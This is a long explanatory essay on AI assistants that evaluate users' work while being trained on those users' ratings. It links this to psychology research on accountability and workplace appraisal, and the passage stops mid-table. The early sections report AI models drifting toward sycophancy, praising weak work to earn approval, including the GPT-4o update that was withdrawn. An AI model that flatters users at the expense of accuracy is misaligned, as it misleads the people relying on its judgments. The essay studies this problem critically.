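# When the evaluator is judged by the person it evaluates

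## An evaluator rewarded by the person it evaluates

People routinely ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate their essays, code and plans. The companies behind these assistants also collect ratings of the evaluations, often from the person whose work the assistant evaluated, and can train later versions of the assistant on those ratings. Some human evaluators are in a similar position. For example, a manager may have to discuss an appraisal with the employee it describes. Psychologists have studied since the 1980s how expecting to answer to someone affects people's judgment.

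Suppose a writer has drafted an essay arguing that her city should close its centre to cars. Her main evidence is that shop takings rose after one street closed to traffic, but the street closed in late November, so Christmas shopping could explain the whole rise. She asks an assistant for comments on the essay, adding that she thinks it is the best thing she has written and hopes to send it to a magazine on Friday. The assistant could reply that the essay is nearly ready and suggest a livelier opening, or it could reply that the evidence does not support the argument and that Friday is too soon. She clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the reply, and the company keeps her click as training data.

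This loop has four steps. First, the evaluator sees the draft and, in this case, the hopes of the author, the person whose work it is judging. It then gives a verdict, which is its conclusion about the work ("nearly ready"), as distinct from its reasons. Next, the author reacts, and a favourable reaction, such as a thumbs-up, is called approval. Finally, an update to the model makes replies of the approved kind more likely in future.

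According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly says that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID, and may train models on it. The writer's remark about her best work can therefore end up in the same training record as the draft, the verdict and the thumbs-up. Neither company says on these pages exactly how it uses the rating in training.

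### How developers train an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which a developer trains a language model, a large neural network that produces text, to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model writes fluently but is not yet an assistant. Given the writer's essay, it might continue with another paragraph about traffic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper's model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, is a convenient example because the later training steps were published in detail.

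The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 prompts (the text a user submits). An example might pair a weak draft with an experienced editor's comments.

In preference training, the third stage, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores usually determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. InstructGPT's reward model was trained using about 33,000 prompts. Nothing in this step checks the shop's takings, so if the rankers tend to prefer encouraging comments, those comments get high scores.

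In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human needs to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage, so a limited number of human judgments guided the model's training far beyond the cases people had reviewed. Raters preferred the answers of a small version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

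The weak point of the procedure is that the reward model learns to predict human approval, which can differ from what is good for people. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and added that training can push a model toward responses that people approve of but that aren't good for them.

Companies still follow this outline, but with more kinds of reward. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says its recent Claude models were pre-trained on large datasets and then given substantial "post-training", the usual name for everything after the first stage. It lists user feedback among the possible training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rewards take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they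 fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The writer's thumbs-up is one influence among several, and much depends on how heavily it is weighted.

### When the rater is the author

When an evaluator is trained on human feedback, it matters a great deal whether the person giving the feedback wrote the work being evaluated. Accounts of this training often use the term "human feedback" without making that distinction.

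Users who rate replies in their own conversations are the clearest case of authors rating their evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta from the heart reactions users leave on its chatbot's replies. Users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, and the hearts cluster in a few areas, including personal writing. The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples and used its scores alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more cheerful, and it also began saying goodbye for no reason, since farewells had tended to receive hearts. The test covered conversations of every kind, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship,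 so we cannot tell from it whether comments on drafts grew softer.

OpenAI used the same kind of signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had weakened its main reward signal, and thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went with the users. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The writer's click is also short-term feedback, since she gives it within minutes,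 while the magazine may take weeks to answer.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers bring their own requests to Anthropic's models, including documents to write or edit and plans to discuss. At each turn a worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, which produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Like an author who asks for feedback, these workers judged replies to material they had supplied, but someone who submits a document because the job requires one probably has less at stake than someone who hopes to be published.

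InstructGPT's raters were mostly third parties. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to prompts that came largely from its customers, though the contractors wrote some prompts themselves, chiefly to get the project started. A contractor might read our writer's request but would have no pride in the essay and would not know where the comments were going. Ouyang and colleagues said their model had learned the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. Using third-party raters does not make the evaluator entirely independent of the author. The researchers were aiming at the user's inferred intention, and a contractor who reads that the writer hopes to submit on Friday may well reward the reply the writer would have liked.

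One serious argument for letting authors do the rating is that, as Han and colleagues point out, hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. The writer knows which magazine she has in mind, what she wants the essay to do, and whether the comments made sense to her. But she is badly placed to judge what she most needs to learn, because if she had noticed the Christmas problem, she would presumably have fixed it before asking for comments.

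### Answering to someone

Psychologists use the word accountability for the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone. A manager writing an appraisal has that expectation, and it can shape the appraisal before the employee responds. An AI assistant need not expect anything, because the writer's rating affects it afterwards, when a training update changes how it tends to evaluate later drafts. The comparison between AI evaluators and workplace raters therefore concerns a shared incentive and does not require the model to feel watched. It applies only when the person rating the assistant's feedback also wrote the work being evaluated. Contractors who rank replies to strangers' prompts are not in the employee's position, because the assistant is not evaluating their work.

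A known audience is one whose opinion on the matter is already known to the person who must answer to it. The writer became a known audience when she called the essay her best work. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who answer to a known audience, and have not already committed themselves, take the low-effort course of saying something acceptable to it.

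Possible results include leniency, which means rating work more favourably than it deserves, and sycophancy, which in AI research means a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. The two often coincide, but not always. An assistant that praises every essay is lenient even if it knows nothing about the writers. If our writer had said that she hated her draft and wanted permission to bin it, a sycophantic assistant might have been too harsh.

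Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace the word sycophancy to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and to Athenians who used false accusations for personal gain. That older sense implies calculation, which the AI usage does not require. They also found that researchers measure the behaviour in at least five ways, and that none of the studies they reviewed examined how people perceive it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses three different measures: how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. Comments on a draft come closest to the third, although "nearly ready" is also a claim that can be wrong. As its title suggests, the paper is part of a dispute about where the tendency comes from. Casper and colleagues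 had already noted that models show it after pre-training alone.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise. Approval causes trouble when a reply earns it by agreeing, rather than by being kind. The assistant could praise the writer's prose and tell her about the November closure in the same reply, and a thumbs-up would then reward useful criticism.

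### Who judges the evaluator, and on what

Proposals for a better arrangement tend to treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether the evaluator is judged by the author or by an independent judge, someone other than the author who decides how good the evaluation was. The second is whether that person judges the verdict or the reasoning behind it. Either the author or an independent judge could judge either one.

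| Who judges the evaluator | Judging the verdict | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The author | The writer gives a thumbs-up because the reply called her essay nearly ready | The writer rates how well the comments explain their objections, whatever she thinks of the conclusion |
| An independent judge | An editor with no stake in the essay decides whether "nearly ready" was right | The editor decides whether the objection about Christmas shopping holds and whether the comments missed anything worse |

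Most real ratings don't fall clearly into one column, because a thumbs-up covers the whole reply and the writer may have clicked it for the verdict, the explanation or the friendly tone. Bai's crowd workers belong mainly in the top row and OpenAI's contractors mainly in the bottom one, but both groups chose between complete answers. Workplace research has a clearer example of the lower right-hand cell. *The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which some raters of job performance expected a supervisor to review their ratings and give them feedback based on how they had justified those ratings.

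The columns correspond roughly to an older distinction between process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability, where they answer for how the judgment turned out, such as whether it was accurate. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, treat these as two ends of a scale, with most real systems somewhere between. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair to blame people for results they cannot control. For example, a magazine may turn down a sound essay because it ran something similar last month. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people end up following the approved steps as a ritual and excusing poor results.

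However, "outcome" does not specify who judges. In the experiments that Patil and colleagues reviewed, the outcome standard was sometimes a statistical model's prediction, sometimes the opinion of supposed experts, and sometimes the reaction of the people who received the decision. For an evaluator of an author's work, that last standard amounts to the author's approval. An evaluator rewarded for being liked could therefore be working under outcome accountability just as much as one rewarded for being right.

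Patil and colleagues also found a flaw in the laboratory evidence, which on the whole favours process accountability. Participants who had to answer for their process usually did not know what their judges counted as a good process, while those who had to answer for outcomes often knew the standard. The experiments therefore varied both what was judged and how much participants knew about the judge, so some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from not knowing what the judge wants to hear. The writer told her assistant what she wanted to hear. Asking her to rate its reasoning would not remove that information. Deleting her remark about Friday would remove some of it, but she would still be the one rating the assistant.

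## What people do when they know the views of those they answer to

An evaluator who knows what the author hopes to hear can say it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators have tested experimentally whether people do this and whether they come to believe what they say. Tetlock set out the theory behind much of this work in a 1985 paper. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of that paper, he assumed that people everywhere have to answer for their conduct and generally want their audience's approval and respect, so someone making a judgment is like a politician with constituents. He also assumed, as many psychologists did at the time, that people are sparing with mental effort and like to make up their minds quickly. In his theory, how people cope with accountability depends on whether they know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken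 a position.

### Tetlock's three responses

Suppose our writer shows her essay to a colleague instead of an AI assistant and tells him it is her best work. He has not yet said what he thinks of it, and he expects to explain his opinion to her over lunch. It is easiest for him to agree with her, a shortcut that Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. Tetlock and colleagues saw a similar pressure on negotiators, who find it harder to compromise when they must justify the deal to the people they represent, because they know those people tend to favour toughness.

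If the colleague doesn't know how she feels about the essay, he cannot take that shortcut. She might be proud of it, or she might want someone to confirm her doubts. Tetlock expected people in this position to think harder, imagining objections from critics on either side and adjusting their view to meet them. He called this pre-emptive self-criticism.

Now suppose that the colleague told her last week that the essay was ready, and she has asked him to explain why. He would now look weak if he moved towards her view, so he puts most of his effort into finding reasons why he was right, which is called defensive bolstering. Tetlock and his co-authors cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors.

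People can combine these responses. A colleague who is unsure of the writer's opinion might guess it, lean toward that guess, and still think carefully about what could be wrong with the essay.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested the three predictions by asking 325 people for their views on four policies then in dispute: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. They told one group that all answers were confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these people knew nothing about their partner's views, some were told the partner was consistently liberal, and some were told the partner was consistently conservative.

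Each person rated the four policies on 7-point scales, such as foolish to wise, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score on which higher numbers meant more liberal attitudes. Each person also wrote down their thoughts and feelings about every issue. The researchers had some people do this before the ratings and others after. Everyone knew about the coming conversation before doing either.

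Two coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of a question a person recognises and how far the person connects them. A participant who wrote only that a civilised society never takes life would score 1. Someone torn between horror at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person would score 3, and someone who also worked out when one concern should outweigh the other would score 5.

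| Person the participant expected to face | Liberalism, thoughts written first | Liberalism, attitudes rated first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, attitudes rated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal partner | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative partner | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

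Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner gave ratings about 0.7 points more liberal than those with no audience, and those expecting a conservative partner gave ratings about 0.4 points more conservative. The researchers suspected that the second shift was smaller because most participants were liberal and the mood around them discouraged moving to the right. People shifted even though the partner was only another participant with no obvious power over them. Those who scored high on social anxiety were no more likely than others to move towards their partner's views.

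When people didn't know their partner's views, by contrast, their average ratings hardly moved, but the complexity of their thoughts rose from 1.56 to 2.05. That is a clear difference between groups, but 2.05 is still well below the 3 given to someone who plainly recognises two sides, so most of these people were only somewhat less one-sided than everyone else. People with a conservative partner only partly fitted the predicted pattern. Their thoughts scored lower for complexity than those of people who didn't know their partner's views, but contained just as even a mixture of points for and against.

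The results for defensive bolstering came from people who rated the policies before writing their thoughts. Among them, all three groups with a partner wrote simpler thoughts than the group without one. The researchers had expected taking a position to make people's thinking more one-sided even in private, but people with no audience scored about the same whichever task came first. In this experiment, people's thinking narrowed when they had both taken a stand and expected to defend it.

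### Why the shift disappeared

People who gave their attitudes first also knew whom they were going to face. Surprisingly, their scores ranged only from 4.50 to 4.71, and the differences between audiences were not statistically significant.

Tetlock's theory had suggested a different result. If people have practised agreeing with their audience until it is nearly automatic, they should do it at once, whether or not they have time to write down their thoughts. The researchers had set out a rival explanation in advance. People preparing for a conversation may try to imagine how the other person sees the issue, which brings that side's arguments to mind, and then base their own opinion partly on those thoughts. On this explanation, only people who wrote first should shift much, and that is what happened. The researchers concluded that the conformity they had observed was largely a product of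 thinking, including a sincere effort to understand the partner's point of view.

I would not make too much of a missing effect in one experiment with about forty people in each group, but the result counts against treating conformity as a reflex. It also weakens the case for giving evaluators more time. A colleague who spends an extra evening with the essay might find the flaw in the Christmas evidence, or he might come to see the essay as the writer sees it and be more impressed.

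People can conform without noticing it, even when conforming takes thought. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes move towards an audience's views deliberately and sometimes quite unconsciously. The timing result fits either case, because people can imagine someone else's view in detail without noticing that their own has changed.

### When accountability improves judgment

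By the end of the 1990s, psychologists had tested the effects of accountability on many kinds of judgment, with mixed results. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if they believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached a judgment than about what they concluded.

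It matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment, because those who have already formed an opinion may use their effort to defend it. In one of Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who knew from the start that they would have to justify a legal judgment remembered the evidence better and did not give undue weight to what they had read first. In another, by Tetlock and Kim (1987), accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test and had a more realistic idea of how often their predictions were right.

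The audience's legitimacy also matters. In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock warned that people who sense an illegitimate audience trying to influence them may assert their own views more strongly or stop making an effort. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the helpful ones are specialised and need careful design.

An author who asks for comments easily meets some of these conditions. Our writer has every right to ask what her colleague thinks, she knows her subject, and he hears about the lunch before he reads the essay. But she has told him her opinion, and he may reasonably doubt that she most wants accuracy this week. An audience can therefore be legitimate and well informed and still encourage agreement.

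Other research suggests that the author's position makes this worse. Reviewing earlier work in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues noted that people adapt their views to an audience mostly when they know or can guess what it thinks, when the issue is not personally important to them, and when the audience has power over them. Someone commenting on another person's draft often has little personal stake in its subject. An author who also decides the evaluator's reward has the kind of power that encourages agreement.

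The same researchers then tested how people judge their own work when they don't know their audience's views. They asked 77 students to write a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade it. Some students expected to defend their grades to a graduate student with a record of publications and writing awards, while the rest graded anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who expected to defend their grades gave themselves 6.31 on average, against 6.82 for the others. In later experiments, Sedikides and colleagues traced the difference to being identifiable. Students who could be identified expected someone to evaluate them and paid more attention to their own weaknesses. The first experiment did not compare the grades with an outside assessment of the essays, so we don't know whether the more modest grades were also more accurate.

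Accountability may have no effect even when it seems well suited to a problem. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that people's moral judgments did not improve significantly, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for their conclusions.

### How careful thinking can make judgment worse

Hiding the audience's views also has a drawback. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, argued that people who try to consider everything will also consider things that do not matter. They gave undergraduates a short description of a student called Robert and asked them to predict his grade average, telling them that the average at their university was about 3.0. Some read only how many hours Robert studied each week, either 31 or 3. Others also read irrelevant details, for example that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball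 a few times a month, or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group had already judged each of these details useless for predicting grades.

The irrelevant details moved everyone's predictions closer to the average, an error that psychologists call the dilution effect. Among people who answered anonymously, predictions were 0.58 points from the average when they knew only Robert's study time, and 0.32 points when they were also given irrelevant details. Among people who expected a taped interview about how they formed impressions, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11 points, which means they had nearly stopped using his study time, the only relevant fact. A second task, in which people judged how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, gave much the same result.

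To test whether people who expect an interview are just being cautious, Tetlock and Boettger gave some participants further evidence that was relevant, such as Robert's great enjoyment of intellectual work. With that evidence, the accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the anonymous ones, so general caution cannot explain the result. The accountable participants' written thoughts suggested that they were working too hard. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality.

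In these participants' defence, people in ordinary conversation mention things because they are relevant, so someone given a list of facts by a researcher may sensibly assume that the facts are there for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger raised this point, although they had told participants that the information might not be useful. The defence is weaker for someone reading an essay, since nobody has promised that every feature of a draft matters. Readers who have to justify their comments to an author whose opinions they don't know might give a clumsy title or an odd choice of example the same attention as the missing evidence about Christmas. Hiding the author's views removes a reason to flatter her, but the evaluator still needs to know which faults are important.

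### When people resist, and when they conform to a method

People do not always adopt an audience's opinion when they know it. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) gave people a business decision to make and told them that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was in fact a poor one. Beforehand, participants had completed a priming task, an exercise meant to put a goal in their minds without announcing it. The goal was getting along with others for some participants and being accurate for others. Some participants also expected to explain their decision to the person who favoured the poor solution.

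People who had the accuracy goal and expected to explain their decision resisted the suggestion and made better decisions than anyone else. Every other group conformed, including people who had the accuracy goal but did not have to explain their decision. Accountability to someone with a known and mistaken opinion improved judgment when people were trying to be right. This is encouraging for training candid evaluators, human or otherwise. But the experiment gave people the goal of accuracy and did not reward them for pleasing the person they answered to. An evaluator whose reward depends on an author's approval has a continuing reason to get along with her, and the effect of a brief reminder to be accurate may not last.

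Outside the laboratory, people also answer to professional groups with settled ideas about how to judge. For *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown recruited staff from several advertising agencies and had them assess 12 advertisements in a simulated meeting. They gave their private opinions, then saw consumer research and predicted how much the public would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to justify their predictions. Among account managers and researchers, whose bosses tend to favour numbers, those who expected to justify themselves relied more on the research than those who did not. Among creative staff, whose bosses tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, those who expected to justify themselves relied on it less.

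Nobody had told these professionals which advertisements to like. They conformed to a way of judging, so accountability pushed the judgments of people in the same agency further apart. Accountability also had a benefit, because accountable staff noticed when the research was a poor guide to the question and relied more on their own judgment. But it made people more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas accountable students in the experiment about Robert had become less confident. The professionals may have felt surer because they had a method they knew their colleagues would respect, although Brown's experiment did not test that explanation.

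Patil and colleagues expected a similar problem in organisations with firm ideas about good procedure, where people who have to answer for their methods may choose whichever method will look most rational to influential colleagues. An AI assistant or a junior editor could likewise learn to write comments in a style that authors find rigorous, with plenty of headings and careful qualifications, and still miss what is wrong with the essay.

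### Private belief or public show

Someone who adopts an audience's view may have come to believe it or may only be saying it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) draws this distinction for intelligence analysts, who write reports for politicians with strong opinions. Accountability can change both what analysts say they think and how they actually think. The chapter warns that judging analysts by how satisfied their readers are could encourage "sycophantic attitude shifting" in support of politicians' mistaken beliefs. But Tetlock and Mellers did not want analysts to ignore politicians, who have legitimate and often urgent questions that an entirely independent agency might neglect.

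The 1989 experiment offers some evidence on which kind of change occurs, because participants' ratings were going to their partner while their written thoughts were supposed to stay confidential. The thoughts shifted too, so people were apparently doing more than feigning agreement in their ratings. Among people who wrote their thoughts before giving ratings, those expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for those expecting a conservative partner and 1.75 and 0.78 for those with no audience.

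When Tetlock and colleagues statistically adjusted the ratings for the thoughts people had listed, the audience's effect shrank but did not disappear. The simplest interpretation is that much of the shift came from a real change in what people were thinking about, and that some people then shifted their public views a little more than their private thoughts would have led them to. This assumes that participants trusted the promise of confidentiality. They also listed their thoughts while expecting the conversation, so some of those thoughts may have been rehearsal for it.

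It is much less clear how long such changes last. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own once the audience has gone. The 1989 paper reports no second set of ratings taken after participants had stopped expecting a conversation, so we cannot tell from it how many would have returned to their earlier views.

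For our writer's colleague, what would help depends on this difference. If he thinks the essay is weak but told her it was ready so that lunch would stay pleasant, the magazine's editor could get his real opinion by asking him in private. But if her enthusiasm led him to read the essay as she does, he may never have noticed the late November closure, and he would recommend the essay to the editor in good faith. To get a different opinion from him, she would have had to withhold hers until he had finished reading.

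## Raters who must face the person they rate

In the 1989 experiment, people expected to discuss questions such as capital punishment with a stranger who had opinions on them but nothing to gain from the answers. A manager who writes an appraisal has to face someone with much more at stake, because the appraisal is about that person and may affect their pay. Workplace researchers call this person the ratee. Since the 1970s, these researchers have run experiments to test whether raters give higher marks when they expect to explain those marks to the ratee.

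Raters can usually guess what a ratee hopes to hear. Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Harris and Schaubroeck, in which people rated their own work more than half a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. That gap would move someone from the middle of a group to above roughly two-thirds of it. Fredholm therefore suggests treating ratees as an audience whose views are known, even if they haven't stated them.

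Managers acknowledge the pressure. *Leniency Bias in the Performance Appraisal Process* (Chambers, 2003) describes a survey in which Bernardin and Villanova asked 44 supervisors and 70 personnel administrators how far raters give undeservedly high marks to avoid confrontation. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent), the supervisors' average answer was 3.9 and the administrators' was 3.8. In a 1987 study by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia, many executives said they had inflated ratings to avoid a clash with a subordinate after recent difficulties. Fredholm reports that they saw these ratings as "discretionary actions that help them manage people more effectively" rather than as mistakes.

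Such answers show what managers believe about appraisals, but not how much having to meet the person they rate raises their ratings. To measure that, researchers have to show every rater the same work and vary what the raters expect to happen afterwards.

### What an expected meeting does to a rating

In one of the earliest experiments, which Chambers dates to 1979, Fisher asked people to act as managers and rate someone who was secretly working with her. She told some of them that they would never deal with this person again and that the person would never see the rating. The others expected to deliver the rating themselves. They gave significantly higher marks than the first group when the person performed badly, but the two groups gave similar marks when the person performed well.

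Ilgen and Knowlton (1980) asked each participant for two ratings of the same person, one that the person would never see and one to share in a feedback session. For poor performers, the rating meant for feedback was higher. The raters evidently had not persuaded themselves that the work was good, because they still gave it a low mark in private. They resemble someone who praises weak work to avoid an unpleasant conversation. However, asking for two ratings encourages people to make them different. A manager who fills in only one form may never decide what rating they would have given in private.

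Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, added the ratee's self-rating to this kind of experiment. Participants played the supervisor of someone they never met, who was supposedly working in another room and whose work they saw on a computer. Some received a favourable self-rating from this subordinate, some an unfavourable one, and some none. The researchers also told some participants to expect to discuss their rating with the subordinate face to face and others to expect to give written feedback, and a third group did not have to answer to the subordinate.

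Supervisors who expected the face-to-face discussion gave significantly higher ratings than those who did not have to answer to the subordinate. Ratings also varied with the subordinate's self-rating, and were highest after a favourable one and lowest after an unfavourable one.

Later accounts differ on how broad the meeting's effect was. Fredholm describes a general rise in ratings, whereas Chambers writes that the effect appeared only for poor performers. The narrower version fits the two earlier experiments better. It also makes more sense, because a manager can tell a good performer the truth without spoiling the meeting.

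Chambers points out that in all these experiments, raters who expected a meeting also lost their anonymity. They may have been lenient because they dreaded the conversation or because the ratee would know who had given the rating. In his own experiment he made sure that no rating was completely anonymous, but none of his hypotheses received full support, and the question remained open.

### Agreeing with ratees or pleasing them

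A rater may follow a subordinate's self-rating because it is evidence about the work, rather than to flatter the subordinate. People often know things about their own work that a rater doesn't, such as which parts they rushed. The supervisors in Klimoski and Inks's experiment who gave low marks after an unfavourable self-rating may have reasoned this way.

Shore and Tashchian (2002), in *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal*, ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They asked 261 undergraduates (average age 25) to rate a fictitious subordinate's work on a clerical task. The work was either very good or moderately poor, and the students saw either a high or a low self-rating before giving their own. High self-ratings raised the marks for poor work. If the students had treated self-ratings as evidence, low ones should also have lowered the marks for good work, but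 they did not.

Self-ratings affected only the marks for poor work. Shore and Tashchian concluded that raters wanted to please the ratee more than they wanted to adopt the ratee's view. An honest rating will disappoint a poor performer who thinks highly of his work, and the rater can prevent that by raising the rating. The rater has no such reason to lower a good performer's rating to match her low opinion of her work, because the honest rating will please her.

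This interpretation is reasonable, but the result has other possible explanations. Moderately poor work is harder to rate than very good work, so a conscientious rater might look to the self-rating for guidance only when the work is moderately poor. Raters may also have ignored good performers' low self-ratings because they took them as modesty. The interpretation also does not explain the low marks that followed unfavourable self-ratings in the 1990 experiment, unless those marks went mainly to poor performers.

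Some of the students in the 2002 experiment also received normative information, an objective standard for comparing the work. This information influenced their ratings more than the self-ratings did, and Shore and Tashchian suggested that the credibility of a source matters more than feeling accountable. That is encouraging for the appraisal of clerical work, but less so for our writer, whose assistant has no objective standard for essays about city centres, only her word that this is the best thing she has written.

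A later experiment on co-workers' opinions gives some support to the 2002 result. In *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance*, Shore, Tashchian and Forrester (2015) told 120 business students that someone had looked up 40 items in a catalogue and calculated a 15% discount on each. The students marked the work with an answer key and found either 5 errors or 12. They then saw ratings that supposedly came from the person's co-workers, and gave their own rating from 1 (extremely poor) to 9 (extremely good).

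| Work the students marked | Average rating after low co-worker ratings | Average rating after high co-worker ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 errors out of 40 | 3.47 | 5.00 |
| 5 errors out of 40 | 4.64 | 6.80 |

Here co-workers' opinions moved the students' ratings both up and down. Although the students had counted the errors themselves, they gave a worker with 12 errors and admiring co-workers a slightly higher average rating than a worker with 5 errors and critical co-workers. One co-worker's opinion had about as much effect as the opinions of three. So people will lower their ratings of good work when co-workers criticize it, though the students in the 2002 experiment did not do so when the ratee had a low opinion of the work. This difference would be expected if raters use co-workers' opinions as evidence but follow ratees' opinions partly to please them, although it comes from comparing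 two separate experiments.

Shore and Tashchian (2007), in *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals*, tested how supervisors' ratings changed when they saw a subordinate's self-rating and when they expected to give the subordinate feedback. For moderately poor work, each made ratings more lenient, and ratings were highest when both applied. For good work, neither had a significant effect.

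Of these raters, the supervisors who saw a self-rating but expected no feedback session are the most like an AI assistant reading a writer's message. They knew what the author thought of the work, and they were lenient even though they had no meeting to dread.

### Answering to someone else

Raters can also answer to someone other than the person they rate, such as their own boss. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) gave 247 undergraduates an in-basket exercise, which simulates a manager's paperwork, in two sessions over two weeks. The students also watched videotaped scenes of four subordinates at work. The researchers had chosen how many good and bad scenes of each subordinate to show, so they knew what an accurate rating would be.

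Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the subordinates more accurately. According to Fredholm, they also paid closer attention to the task and took more and better notes, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Mero and Motowidlo also told one group of students that the subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. In that group, students who had to justify their ratings gave more favourable ones than students who did not. They were lenient because the person they answered to seemed to want higher ratings, not because they had to please a subordinate.

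Students who had to justify their ratings and had received no hint rated most accurately. Among students who were told that women's previous ratings had been too low, having to justify the ratings made no difference. One proposed explanation is that these students would have found it hard to defend raising only women's ratings. If so, having to write down reasons somewhat limits how far people will go to satisfy an audience, at least when they cannot think of a respectable reason for what the audience wants.

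An audience can also push ratings down. In a 1994 experiment by Corrigan, which Fredholm summarises, some raters answered to a supervisor and had heard that this supervisor considered the subordinate's performance "poor and ineffective". They rated less accurately than people who did not know the supervisor's view. Answering to a supervisor whose view they did not know made no difference to raters' accuracy. Fredholm suspected that the raters did not feel very accountable, because the supervisor was the instructor of a class of 1,200 and nobody had warned them that the instructor might challenge their ratings.

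### Two audiences at once

Managers often answer both to the person they rate and to their own boss. Fredholm tested this combination on about 120 women studying introductory psychology. They watched a 15-minute lecture by a graduate teaching assistant and rated it on 7-point scales. All expected to meet the assistant about a week later to explain and justify their ratings. Some also expected a faculty member to review the ratings, and others expected to defend them to that faculty member in person.

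Fredholm compared the average of each student's ratings with the average given by 12 graduate students with expertise in performance appraisal. She also tested the students' memory of the lecture by giving them a list of real and invented events and asking which had happened. The memory score is the share of real events they recognised minus the share of invented ones they accepted.

| Whom the student expected to answer to | Error in average rating | Memory score |
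|---|---|---|
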